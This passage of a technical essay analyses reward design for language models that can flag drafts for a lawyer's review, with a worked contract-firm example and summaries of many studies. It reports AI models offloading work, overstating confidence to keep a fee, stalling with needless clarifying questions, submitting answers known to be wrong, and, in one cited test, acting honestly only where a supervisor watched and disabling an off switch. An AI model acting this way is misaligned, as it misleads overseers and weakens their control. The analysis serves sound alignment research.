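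The evidence that the reasoner had become lazy is that the next step changed little when the researchers blocked attention to the reasoner's words. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Before training, both agents had substantial influence by this measure, but the reasoner's eventually fell almost to zero.

This measure of influence is better evidence than the accuracy figures, because the fall from 75.0% to 74.4% on 500 problems is a difference of only three problems. An instruction against trivial replies brought accuracy to 75.6% and recovered some, but not all, of the reasoner's influence. A larger comparison, across seven sets of problems, is more telling. The trained pair averaged 52.0%, while the same base model trained to work alone averaged 55.1%. High influence doesn't show that a step was useful,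 because a misleading step can also change what comes next.

The training objective that favoured short conversations shows how laziness can arise without any reward for help. It divided each turn's contribution to the update by the number of turns, so each turn in a three-turn conversation counted for a third, while each turn in a six-turn conversation with the same reward counted for a sixth. Conversations with blank or copied replies tended to be shorter early in training, so the model learned more from them. Removing the division, rewarding influential steps and rewarding restarts after a bad start raised the average to 58.4%. Later work that rewards each partner for the difference it makes follows the same idea.

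This study's result supports one part of the argument about drafts, the claim that shared credit lets one contributor go idle. But neither agent in the study was an expert or could flag anything.

### Small models that ask larger ones

Asking a larger model for advice is closer to flagging a draft. In *Learning to Ask* (October 2026), Kim, Li and Lee trained a 7-billion-parameter model that could consult a larger one once per problem. Before training, the small model often asked less on harder problems, and the advice often lowered its accuracy.

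To decide when asking was appropriate, the researchers ran the small model 16 times on each problem without help. In the main version, they marked a problem for advice if the model solved it in at most 12 of the 16 attempts. This cutoff, a success rate of 0.75, is the same as the contract firm's by coincidence. The model received a reward of 1 for asking about a marked problem or not asking about an unmarked one, and 0 otherwise.

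This affects effort differently from full credit, because the model could not earn a reward for asking on an easy problem by working badly. The marks came from attempts made without access to the advisor and stayed fixed during this stage. The reward for asking also did not depend on whether the advice led to a right answer.

After this training, the model asked for help on about 20% of problems in an easier mathematics set and 85% in a much harder one. When programming, it usually wrote some code before it asked. Late in training, this was true of over 90% of the attempts in which it asked for help, and in the version with the 0.75 cutoff, the share was close to 100% for most of training. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model writes first and asks if the result looks wrong because it can judge a finished program more easily than it can write a correct one, but they did not measure this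 directly.

An attempt counts toward that share if any code appears before the call, however careless, so the model may have put in less effort without lowering the share. In mathematics, the model tended to ask earlier on harder problems. That may be sensible, since it has less to contribute when it can't find a way to start, but a model that gave up too soon would produce the same pattern.

A final training stage added reward for right answers. Kim and colleagues warn that rewarding a whole attempt only for its final answer can encourage too many calls, as the calculation for full credit predicts. So when rewarding what the model wrote before the call, they gave the right answer only a fifth of its usual weight. On mathematics problems, accuracy barely changed, while calls fell by about 35–40% on the easier problems and by only about 3% on the hardest. This shows that a model can learn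 to ask for help and still do some of its own work, but the reward here was designed to prevent offloading.

*RelayLLM* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to rewarding help that achieves nothing. Its small models could have a larger "teacher" model write part of an answer. If every attempt in a group got the problem wrong, those that had called the teacher earned a small reward equal to the share of the text the teacher wrote. If at least one attempt succeeded without the teacher, the attempts that did so earned a bonus. If only attempts that called the teacher succeeded, those that hadn't called it lost a point.

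Unlike the fixed marks, these categories depend on how the model performs during training. If the model stops solving a problem alone, that problem moves into the category where working alone is penalised. This could reinforce dependence, though the rule also gives a reward of 1.5 for solving a problem alone and at most 1 for solving it with help. In practice, dependence stayed low. The teacher wrote about 1% of the text for the larger of the two small models, compared with 0.4% under a simpler reward that only subtracted the teacher's share from the score.

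When the larger of the two small models worked without the teacher, its average accuracy on two hard competition sets fell from 15.0% to 11.9%. The same model averaged 13.2% when trained without a teacher and 10.4% before any training, so training with help may have taught it slightly less about solving hard problems alone. This is weak evidence, because the gap between the two trained models is less than one problem out of the 60 in the two sets, and they trained on different selections of problems. On easier sets, the model trained with the teacher still did better than the comparison methods when it worked alone.

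Reliance on help can also shrink as a model improves. In *EAPO* (2025), a model in training called on expert models often at first and much less later, while its final accuracy stayed stable. The paper concludes that the model had absorbed what the experts taught it. The contract firm would hope for the same result from its corrections.

Habits of asking for help can also transfer between tasks. In the *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* experiments by Trinh and colleagues, a model trained only on database tasks also asked more relevant questions in programming tasks and found more of the missing information. Training only on programming tasks brought the same improvements in database tasks. Wasteful habits may transfer too, so a developer can't assume that a badly set charge on one kind of contract will affect only that kind.

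### The missing experiment on feigned uncertainty

Searches of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study in which a language model learned to feign uncertainty because its corrected outputs earned reward. The searches were not exhaustive and did not cover forums or news reports, so such a study may exist. For now, the prediction is based on the reward calculation and on experiments about related behaviours.

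In the closest of these experiments, Fang and colleagues found that small language models always called a stronger model if its correct answers earned them as much reward as their own. This is offloading under almost the same rule as rewarding expert-corrected outputs. But these models could call for help directly, so they had no need to report false doubt.

There is better evidence that incentives can distort stated confidence in the opposite direction. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, put a language model in the role of an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. The user sees the agent's stated confidence and can do the task herself instead, in which case the agent earns nothing. The researchers told the model its true probability of success, but it still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

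For the model, losing the fee is like receiving zero credit for a corrected output, and it can avoid that loss by claiming high confidence. The result therefore illustrates hidden uncertainty. The model was told about the fee in a prompt and was not trained on it, so the result shows that a model can act on such an incentive once it has been described, but not whether reward alone would teach the same behaviour. When the model had to estimate its own accuracy on real tasks, the incentive also made its stated confidence less accurate.

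In the mathematical part of the same paper, Arghal and colleagues identify a reason to feign doubt that is unrelated to corrections. The user learns whether the agent would have failed only if she gives it the task, so an agent that expects to fail can report low confidence, lose the fee and keep its reputation. In their two-round game, this can be worthwhile only if the user believes that most agents are dishonest. A model trained one question at a time has no reputation to protect, but a developer who rewards it over a long series of tasks could create a similar incentive.

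### From a bad action to a voluntary flag

The driving experiments show that training can favour behaviour that brings in an expert, even when that behaviour ruins the learner's own performance, and that the damage may appear only when the expert is gone. Both points should apply to any learner that is rewarded for an expert's work, but the size of the effect may differ. The cars had to learn everything from scratch, so a policy that relied on rescue never learned to drive. A language model starts with a good deal of skill, and developers often penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour, so its ability to draft contracts would probably decline more slowly and might never disappear completely.

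The trigger for help also differs. The expert stepped in only after the car did something wrong, so rewarding rescues directly favoured bad driving. A model with a voluntary flag can write a good draft and still flag it, so it earns no extra reward for writing a bad one. The driving case is closer to systems where poor work triggers help, such as one in which a lawyer skims every draft and rewrites those that look wrong, or one in which software sends drafts for review when several samples disagree.

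The remedy, a penalty for takeovers, carries over least well. It was safe in EGPO because the expert checked every action, so the car could lower the penalty only by driving in a way the expert accepted. If a lawyer sees only the drafts a model flags, the model can avoid the penalty by writing better drafts, but also by leaving bad ones unflagged, which takes no new skill. Neither driving experiment could have revealed hidden uncertainty, because the learner could not hide a mistake from its supervisor.

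## Setting the charge for a review

Free full credit puts the model's break-even point at 0.95, while the contract firm wants it at 0.75. The simplest repair is to keep full credit and deduct a charge, c, from the reward each time a draft goes to the lawyer. A flagged draft then earns q − c on average, where q is the expected score of her correction, and an unflagged draft earns p. Flagging pays when

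p < q − c.

A review is worthwhile for the firm when p < q − C, where C is the review's real cost. The two conditions match when c = C. In the contract example, a charge of 0.20 moves the break-even point to 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75.

The developer has to know C to set this charge, but doesn't have to know p or q for each question, because the reward is based on the scores of real drafts and corrections, which already reflect them. On the badly written clause, where the lawyer is right only 55% of the time, a flag earns 0.35 on average. A draft with p = 0.40 earns more, so training pushes the model to submit it. This is also what the firm wants, since the review isn't worth paying for.

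The charge for a review has to be part of the reward, because when the prompt only stated the charge, the models that You and colleagues tested kept consulting an expert even if the charge exceeded the benefit.

### What a wrong charge costs

Suppose the firm's questions are spread evenly over every value of p from 0 to 1. If the model flags everything below a threshold t, the lawyer reviews a share t of the questions, and each of those is worth 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 to the firm. The others are worth p each. The average value per question is

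0.75t + (1 − t²)/2.

The table applies this formula to four charges. The last column is net of the real review cost of 0.20, regardless of the charge.

| Charge c | Model flags when p is below | Share reviewed | Wrong answers sent out unreviewed, per 100 questions | Average value per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 95% | 0.1 | 0.761 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 75% | 3.1 | 0.781 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 45% | 15.1 | 0.736 |
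| 0.95 or more | never | 0% | 50 | 0.500 |

With questions spread like this, the loss from a wrong charge is half the square of the error, as long as the model still flags something. If the charge is off by 0.05, the firm loses about 0.001 per question, so a rough estimate of C is good enough. An error of 0.20 in either direction loses it 0.02. But a charge can be too high by any amount, while one that is too low by more than 0.20 becomes a payment. If the charge is so high that the model never flags, the firm loses 0.28 per question.

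The even spread often understates how wasteful free reviews would be, because it includes so many questions that the model usually gets wrong.

Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* describes a charge that was too low in a commercial product. Cursor makes a code editor, and Composer is its programming model. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The share of edits fell until the company noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward. This differs from full credit because Composer earned no credit for a corrected output, and asking only let it avoid a possible loss without penalty. The company wanted some clarifying questions, but the reward never made asking one more a bad choice.

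### How a high charge hides uncertainty

Suppose the charge is 0.50 and a question has p = 0.60. A flag earns 0.45 and a submission earns 0.60, so training favours submitting, although a review would be worth 0.15 more to the firm. Training favours submitting even though a review would be worth more for every question with p between 0.45 and 0.75, which is 30% of the questions in the table.

If the model flags drafts directly, it may stop flagging these. If software flags any draft with a stated confidence below 75%, the model can avoid the charge only by stating a higher figure. Stating an honest 60% leads to a review and an expected reward of 0.45, while stating an inflated 80% avoids the review and raises the expected reward to 0.60. A charge that is too high therefore trains the model to hide uncertainty, just as full credit with no charge trains it to feign uncertainty, because misreporting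 earns a higher reward.

The lawyer can't easily tell from the drafts she reviews whether the charge is set correctly. If it is too low, she sees many good drafts that didn't need her review. If it is too high, drafts she should have seen never reach her, and those that do seem more worth her time. In the example, 62.5% of flagged drafts are wrong at a charge of 0.20 and 77.5% at a charge of 0.50, so a developer who judged the flags by how often they were justified would conclude that the higher charge worked better.

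The charge must also fall on the decision that caused the review. In Li and colleagues' driving experiment, a constant takeover cost left the car parked. It seems to have failed largely because it often fell on an action that was already correct.

### When a wrong answer does extra harm

So far, a wrong answer has lost the firm only the point that a right one would have earned. Some mistakes do more damage, such as a wrong liability cap that a client relies on. Let H be the harm from a wrong answer beyond the lost point, in the same units.

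An unreviewed draft is then worth p − H(1 − p), because it is wrong with probability 1 − p. A review is worth q − H(1 − q) − C, since the lawyer's own errors do the same harm. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives a threshold of

q − C/(1 + H).

With H = 4, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.20/5 = 0.91, so the firm now wants a review of any draft less likely than that to be right. If the reward still gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the charge has to fall to 0.04 to match this threshold.

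If the charge stayed at 0.20, the firm would miss out on worthwhile reviews. At p = 0.80, for example, the model would submit its draft, which is worth 0.80 − 4 × 0.20 = 0 to the firm, when a review would be worth 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.55.

The developer can instead include the harm in the reward, giving −4 for a wrong answer and keeping the charge at the full 0.20. This is the same rule on a different scale, because multiplying every reward in the first version by five and subtracting four gives the second version. If the training algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, the updates are identical. If it doesn't, they are five times as large, and the developer may need a smaller learning rate.

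The two versions give different thresholds when harm varies between questions and the model can't tell which ones are serious. Suppose H is 0 on half the questions and 4 on the other half. Charging 0.20 on the first half and 0.04 on the second averages 0.12, so the model would learn a threshold of 0.83. The firm's best single threshold uses the average harm of 2, which gives 0.95 − 0.20/3, or about 0.88. Putting the harm into the reward produces that threshold without further adjustment, so it's the safer choice unless the seriousness of a question is clear from its text.

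### What the right charge leaves unsolved

A correct charge also encourages effort. In the earlier example, where extra reasoning cost 0.05, full credit with no charge gave the model 0.95 for flagging without trying and 0.85 for thinking and submitting. A charge of 0.20 lowers the reward for flagging without trying to 0.75, so the model earns more by doing the work. With this charge, the reward for each of the four possible behaviours equals its value to the firm.

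The charge gives the model no reason to improve the drafts it still flags. Suppose extra reasoning would raise p only from 0.3 to 0.6. Flagging at once earns 0.75 and reasoning before flagging earns 0.70, so training favours a careless draft. This is the right outcome if the lawyer does equally well with any draft and the model's version has no other use, because the reasoning would only waste computing time.

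This outcome is wrong if the firm wants the model to learn this kind of question. Improving from 0.3 to 0.6 has no value today, but it may be a step toward 0.9, where the firm could skip the review and gain 0.15 per question. The reward for a single flagged draft doesn't reflect that later gain. The developer could raise the charge above C to force more attempts, but on live work, drafts that the firm wanted reviewed would then go out without review.

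A flat charge is also wrong if poor drafts take longer to fix. Suppose correcting a decent draft takes $40 of the lawyer's time and correcting a careless one takes $60. In units of reward, those amounts are 0.20 and 0.30. If the model can avoid the careless draft with 0.05 worth of reasoning, the firm saves a net 0.05, but a flat charge doesn't reward the model for that saving.

Charging for the time each review actually took would restore that incentive, but it would also favor drafts that look right, whether or not they are, because those are the quickest to review. If a lawyer approves a smooth but mistaken draft in two minutes, the charge is low, and unless someone independently grades the version she approved, the score is high. Review time also varies with the lawyer and the contract, which adds noise.

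### Charges that hold reviews to a budget

Many firms decide how much to review based on the hours their lawyers have available, without working out what a review costs. For these firms, a developer can let the charge adjust until the number of reviews fits those hours, as Peng and colleagues did with takeovers in their driving experiment.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a standard form of the rule. The charge starts at zero, changes in proportion to how far each episode's cost was from the budget, and is capped at a fixed maximum.

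Suppose the firm's lawyer can review 30% of drafts. After each batch of training, the software computes

new charge = old charge + 0.5 × (share flagged − 0.30).

If questions are again spread evenly and the model adapts fully to each new charge, the share flagged is 0.95 − c.

| Batch | Charge | Share flagged | Excess over the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95.0% | 65.0 points |
| 2 | 0.325 | 62.5% | 32.5 points |
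| 3 | 0.488 | 46.3% | 16.3 points |
| 4 | 0.569 | 38.1% | 8.1 points |
| 5 | 0.609 | 34.1% | 4.1 points |
| Eventually | 0.650 | 30.0% | none |

The excess halves with each batch because the step size is 0.5. With a step size of 1.5, the second charge would be 0.975, which is more than any correction is worth, so a model that adapted fully would stop flagging. In theory, the charge then comes back down and settles at 0.65. In practice, the model learns only from actions that appear in its training samples. Once no attempt contains a flag, lowering the charge doesn't change any attempt's reward, and the model may never learn that the charge has fallen.

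Real models also adapt with a delay, so a charge that looks too low may prove high enough once the model has adapted. *Learning When to Act* (2026) includes a case where adjusting the charge failed. On a simulated pendulum, with a budget of 0.01 and a step size of 0.01, a learner with an adjusting charge broke a hard limit about 8% of the time. The final models broke it 43% of the time on average, with very large differences between training runs.

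Even when the adjustment works, the charge it finds doesn't depend on C. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) calls this charge the shadow price of the budget, an economics term for the value of one more unit of a scarce resource. Here the shadow price is 0.65, because the next draft in line has p = 0.30 and a review would improve it by 0.65. The review would cost only 0.20. The firm is short of lawyers' time and should buy more hours. At this budget, its average value per question is 0.68, compared with 0.781 at the right charge. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives every budget its own multiplier, which makes the dependence on the budget explicit.

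The opposite mistake appears as the model improves. Suppose later training leaves p spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. No review is worth 0.20 any more, but the rule keeps lowering the charge until 30% of drafts are flagged, which happens at a charge of 0.09. The lawyer then spends her time on questions the model gets right 80% to 86% of the time, because the 30% budget, which was meant as a maximum, now works as a quota.

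A developer can avoid this by charging the real cost of a review, 0.20, plus an adjustable surcharge that can't go below zero. While the lawyer's time is scarce, the surcharge settles at 0.45, so the total charge is still 0.65. When the model improves, the surcharge falls to zero, the total falls only to 0.20, and the unneeded reviews stop.

A system can also keep to a budget by ranking cases instead of setting a charge. In *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), the best rule for a system that may query an expert on a share β of cases is to query only where the expected gain exceeds the (1 − β) quantile of all gains. With a 30% budget and evenly spread questions, that cutoff is 0.65, the same figure the adjusting charge reaches. Ranking finds the cutoff immediately but needs an estimate of the gain for every case. Like the adjusting charge, it doesn't account for whether the last few reviews are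 worth their cost.

The firm can also meet its budget while sending the lawyer the wrong drafts. If it picked 30% of drafts for review at random, its average value would be 0.575, compared with 0.68 when the model flags its weakest ones. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks for this problem by comparing its method with gates that make the same number of calls at random steps or at the start of each episode.

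### When nobody grades the unflagged drafts

All these calculations assume that the developer can score a draft the model didn't flag. That is easy when the training questions have known answers, but a firm that trains on live work may have no score for an answer that went straight to the client. If the software counts such answers as right, submitting earns 1 every time, flagging earns at most 1 − c, and the model learns never to flag. Random audits can restore the incentive to flag. The firm checks a fraction a of the unflagged answers and deducts 1/a for each wrong one, so a submission earns 1 − a × (1 − p) × (1/a) = p on average, provided the audits catch every error in the answers checked. With a 5% audit the deduction is 20, so on average nineteen wrong answers in twenty still earn 1 and the other earns −19. At p = 0.60, this raises the standard deviation of the reward from about 0.5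 to 2.8, and training needs far more samples to average out the noise. The form of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation would also cancel the effect of the larger deduction, because a single audited error in a group of eight otherwise equal rewards gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the deduction is 2 or 20.

### Paying for good questions

Published reward tables rarely use a single flat charge. In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues gave a reward of 0.3 for a question that uncovered a missing item (a "blocker"), deducted 0.1 for a useless question, and added the share of blockers uncovered by the end.

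These numbers also imply a break-even point. A typical task has about four blockers, so uncovering one adds 0.3 plus roughly 0.25 in final coverage. If a question has a probability h of uncovering a new blocker, asking it raises the expected reward when 0.55h > 0.1(1 − h), or when h is above about 15%. Without the coverage term, the threshold would be 25%. This scheme is lenient towards asking, and Trinh and colleagues chose the unequal reward and penalty to encourage the model to explore. It still discourages asking too many questions. An agent that asked fifty questions and found four of five blockers would end with −2.6, while one that found the same four without a wasted question would end with 2.0.

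The measure that the reward is meant to improve is Ask-F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that hit a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so the agent that asks fifty questions, with 80% recall and 8% precision, scores only 14.5%. Trinh and colleagues didn't train on Ask-F1 directly because it gives only one number for a whole attempt, whereas the agent gets 0.3 or −0.1 for each question.

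They trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Separate runs covered programming and databases, each with 120 training tasks and 30 held-out tasks. Precision, recall and the share of tasks passed within three attempts all rose on the held-out tasks in both fields. Gains also carried over from one field to the other, but they were smaller. With 30 tasks, one extra pass moves the pass rate by more than three percentage points, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

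Without further training, models in the same tests tended to ask too few questions, although there was no penalty for asking. GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two per task. When Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions on database tasks, the researchers classed 20 of its failures as alignment failures. In 8 of those, it submitted an answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong. Models can hide uncertainty even without a charge for review, so a developer starting from a model like these may need to reward good questions before penalizing bad ones.

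HiL-Bench tests whether a model notices missing information, which is a different skill from judging whether a problem is too hard. Its designers rejected any blocker that an agent could guess, look up or infer. Reference models passed at most 5% of the tasks without asking, and at least one model had to pass close to 90% once it had all the answers. In the contract example's terms, p is almost 0 and q is about 0.9, so there is little to offload. The result doesn't show that the same rewards would teach a model which questions it can get right alone.

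### Charging for unneeded questions

In *PACT*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated household robot to choose between acting on its guess about what a person wants and asking first. Their reward covers four outcomes and includes a charge, c_ask.

| | The robot's own guess was good enough | The robot's own guess was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robot acts | 1 | −1 |
| Robot asks | −c_ask | 1 − c_ask |

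If p is the chance that the guess is good enough, acting earns 2p − 1 on average and asking earns 1 − p − c_ask, where c_ask is the charge for asking. Asking therefore earns more on average when p is below (2 − c_ask)/3. This threshold is 0.60 at a charge of 0.20, and would rise only to 0.67 with no charge.

Full credit would lead to a much higher threshold. The table deducts one point for a wrong action, on top of the lost reward, so H = 1. The simulated person always gives the true answer, so q = 1. The harm formula then gives a threshold of 1 − 0.20/2 = 0.90. The table's threshold is lower because of the bottom left cell, where a robot that asks a needless question loses the point as well as the charge. Under full credit, it would still earn 1 minus the charge because the outcome is good. A contract firm that copied this table with c_ask set to its real review cost would get too few reviews.

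The bottom row also means that once the robot asks, its reward is higher if its own guess was bad. This does no harm in the work of He and colleagues, because the guesses come from separate components that learn from separate feedback, and the reward affects only the choice to ask. But a language model that writes both the draft and the flag with the same weights could raise its reward by making flagged drafts worse.

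A second version of the robot learned from two penalties, one for asking and one for a mistake made without asking. Under these penalties, asking is better when the chance of a mistake exceeds c_ask/c_err. This agrees with the harm formula if q = 1 and the penalty for a mistake is 1 + H. Both trained versions had strong task accuracy and asked fewer questions than a model prompted with two worked examples, which asked the most. They also tended to ask a lot in the first days and less as they built up a history with the person. There was also a hard daily limit on questions, so the charge was not the only thing keeping the number down.

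He and colleagues compare methods by Clarification Utility, which is accuracy divided by 1 plus the number of questions per step. This formula implicitly charges for each question. One more question raises the score only if it improves the chance of success by more than the current score, so a robot scoring 0.6 needs a gain of more than 60 percentage points. For the contract firm's evenly spread questions, the score would be highest if the model flagged only drafts with p below about 0.38. A developer who used this measure to choose a model would get one that asks too rarely, however carefully the training charge had been set.

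### Three sizes of penalty

The most direct evidence on the size of a charge comes from a setting where another AI system provides the help. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to query stronger models while reasoning. It could choose among three levels of help, with a higher charge for each higher level. The stronger model received only the query, not the problem, so the small model couldn't hand over the whole task.

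A right answer earned 1 − λ × relative cost, and a wrong answer earned 0. The relative cost, which included the small model's computing time, ran from 0 for the cheapest attempt at a problem to 1 for the most expensive. The same query could therefore leave the reward unchanged in one group of attempts and reduce it by the full λ in another.

Lee and colleagues compared penalty settings of λ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. In all three cases the model learned to make several queries per problem, although its earlier training examples contained only one query each. The setting mainly affected which level of help the model requested. At 0.05, it gradually shifted toward the more heavily penalized levels, while at 0.1 and 0.2 it kept to the least penalized. At 0.2, some correct answers received a negative advantage, so the update made them less likely.

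For example, if seven of eight attempts in a group are right and only one of the right answers is penalized, the rewards at λ = 0.2 are six 1s, one 0.8 and one 0. The average is 0.85, so the penalized right answer scores below average. At λ = 0.1, it would earn 0.9, above the average of 0.8625. With this smaller penalty, a right answer falls below the average only if all eight are right. Lee and colleagues used 0.1 for their main model, which solved 46.0% of a set of hard problems at least once in eight tries, compared with 21.2% for the model they started from.

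They charged only right answers so that the model would gain nothing by failing without a review. In the contract example, this would change the break-even point from q − c to q(1 − c), or from 0.75 to 0.76, which hardly matters when the lawyer is nearly always right. It matters more on the badly written clause, where q is 0.55. The break-even point there is 0.44, but the firm wants 0.35, so the model would flag a draft with p = 0.40 and the firm would pay 0.20 for an improvement of 0.15.

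## Choosing whether the draft or the correction gets the credit

The right penalty for using expert review determines when the model should flag a draft, but the developer must still decide what the model should learn from a draft the lawyer has rewritten. If the model writes 30 days and the lawyer changes it to 45, the developer has to choose whether the score for her version should make the model's wording or the lawyer's more likely.

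Roboticists face the same decision when a safety system overrides a robot. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists four records that the software can learn from after an override. All four use the reward from the executed action but differ in which action gets the credit. The table applies them to the contract example, where z is the score of the lawyer's version and c is the review charge.

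| What the software learns from | Tokens it updates | Score it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The original action | The model's draft and flag | z |
| The original action, with a penalty | The model's draft and flag | z − c |
| The executed action | The lawyer's text | z |
| Both | The model's draft and flag, and the lawyer's text | z − c for the model's tokens, z for the lawyer's |

The first two rows give full credit, but the second adds a penalty. That penalty can be constant, or it can grow with the distance between the original action and the executed one. For text, that distance would be the size of the lawyer's edit. Misra and colleagues use edit size as a penalty.

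### Why the draft shouldn't earn the lawyer's score

GRPO applies one advantage to every token in an attempt, so under full credit the draft's tokens are also rewarded for the lawyer's correction. Suppose the model attempts a question eight times with a charge of 0.20. It flags one right draft and one wrong draft, which earn 0.75 each, and submits two right drafts, which earn 1 each, and four wrong ones, which earn 0. The average reward is 0.4375. If the software instead scores the draft tokens on the draft alone, the average is 0.375, because three of the eight drafts are right.

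| Attempts | Advantage of every token under full credit | Advantage of the draft tokens if scored alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 right draft, flagged | +0.3125 | +0.625 |
| 1 wrong draft, flagged | +0.3125 | −0.375 |
| 2 right drafts, submitted | +0.5625 | +0.625 |
| 4 wrong drafts, submitted | −0.4375 | −0.375 |

Under full credit, training makes the same wrong figure more likely when the model flags it and less likely when the model submits it. Training reinforces a correct flagged draft no more than a wrong one, so the model learns which figure is correct only from the drafts it submits, and it submits fewer as it flags more.

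A draft full of hedges probably makes a flag more likely, because a language model chooses each token based on the text so far. If flagging gets a higher reward than the group's average, training reinforces the hedges along with the flag, even when the facts in the draft are right.

The developer can avoid this by splitting the reward within an attempt. The draft tokens get the draft's own score, y. The tokens for the choice to flag or submit get the net result of that choice, which is z − c after a flag and y after a submission. The model then has a reason to improve every draft, and its break-even point for flagging stays at q − c, or 0.75. Unlike draft credit for the whole attempt, a split reward still credits the flag tokens for the correction.

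This design is inferred from the reward rule, and it has practical difficulties. Someone has to grade the draft before the lawyer changes it. The same weights produce both the draft and the flag, so an update aimed at one can affect the other.

The right reward is harder to choose for reasoning that comes before both the draft and the flag. If that reasoning is rewarded only for the draft's score, the model has no incentive to look for doubts that would justify a flag but wouldn't improve the draft. If it is rewarded for the final result, it again gets credit for the lawyer's work. A developer could have the model finish the draft and then assess it in a separate passage, which would get the same reward as the flag.

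The split can also reward effort that has no immediate value. In the earlier example, extra reasoning raised p from 0.3 to 0.6 at a cost of 0.05, on a draft that the lawyer was going to correct anyway. Under the split, the draft tokens would gain 0.30 from that reasoning, so training would favour it even though the firm would lose 0.05 each time. That loss may be worthwhile if the firm wants the model to handle such questions alone one day.

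### Imitating the correction

The developer can also train the model to write the lawyer's corrected answer. The software shows the model the client's question and raises the probability of each word in that answer. If the software leaves the flag out of this update, the model gets no direct reward for flagging, though it still learns only from corrections to drafts it flagged.

A correction can be a bad example to copy. The lawyer may have phoned the client and added a fact that appears nowhere in the contract. A model trained on her answer could learn to state such facts when it has no source for them.

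*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) measured how good people's corrections are in robotics. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks and took over when they thought it was failing or making too little progress. The researchers compared each action with the best one according to a separately trained policy. After an action that a person took during a takeover, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best action. For people's demonstrations of the tasks, the figure was 1.91. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal.

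People also corrected the robot toward solutions other than the one it eventually learned, such as gripping an object from the left instead of the right. Either grip can work, but imitating every correction can leave a policy split between them. Similarly, a model that learns from two lawyers who word the same clause differently could mix their versions badly.

The people correcting the robot were steering its arm with a hand controller mid-task, so a lawyer with time to read should produce better corrections. The robots still benefited from a little imitation. Teegavarapu and colleagues gave imitation a small weight alongside the task reward, because even a poor correction guided early learning better than random exploration. HG-DAgger, which relies on imitating the corrections, learned something in their tests but did worse than their own method.

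### Algorithms that respond to corrections and algorithms that don't

The learning algorithm matters as well as the record it learns from. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse what different algorithms learn when a supervisor can replace their actions. At each step in their model:

1. The policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions.
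2. A selection rule, which represents the supervisor, determines the action that the agent actually carries out. The rule can inspect the whole policy, including what it would do in other situations.
3. The environment returns a reward and a new situation, which depend only on the executed action.

Without a supervisor, the standard learning objectives all lead to an optimal policy. With one, they can lead to different policies.

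Direct reward maximisation compares whole policies by the total reward they collect. Evolution strategies do this by trying many variations of a policy and favouring the best. Replacements affect the total, so the algorithm adapts to them.

Q-learning instead estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate for the executed action toward

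reward + γ × (highest Q in the next situation),

where γ is a discount on later rewards. The highest value can belong to an action that the supervisor would block. Nothing in this target depends on the supervisor, so Q-learning converges on the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened.

Sarsa is similar to Q-learning, but it uses the value of the next action instead of the highest value available. When a supervisor can replace the agent's actions, "the next action" is ambiguous. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the policy and converges on the same result as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent actually carried out, so it accounts for replacements at later steps but not for the replacement of the current action. In some environments, its equations have no solution.

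Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small environment where an agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation or 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw earns one point more in either setting. Before a real task, the supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the policy cheats in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the setting it didn't choose. The last column of the table follows from these rules.

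| Algorithm | Setting it chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Behaves honestly | Cheats | 2.7 |

Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy earned the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor was looking. An agent that was honest in both settings would have averaged a reward of 1.8. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low reward, because the supervisor can see them cheat.

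Ignoring the supervisor has drawbacks too. In another test, Q-learning left its off switch alone, as the designers wanted, but also drank whisky that made its later moves erratic. The evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Each algorithm treated the switch and the whisky alike because both changed the agent's actions from outside its policy.

In all these tests the replacements lowered the agent's reward, so an algorithm that responded to them learned to avoid them. A lawyer's correction usually raises the reward, so the same kind of algorithm would teach a model to seek it out. Langlois and Everitt didn't study GRPO, but because it scores whole attempts, it should behave like direct reward maximisation under full credit.

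### Why ignoring corrections doesn't stop offloading

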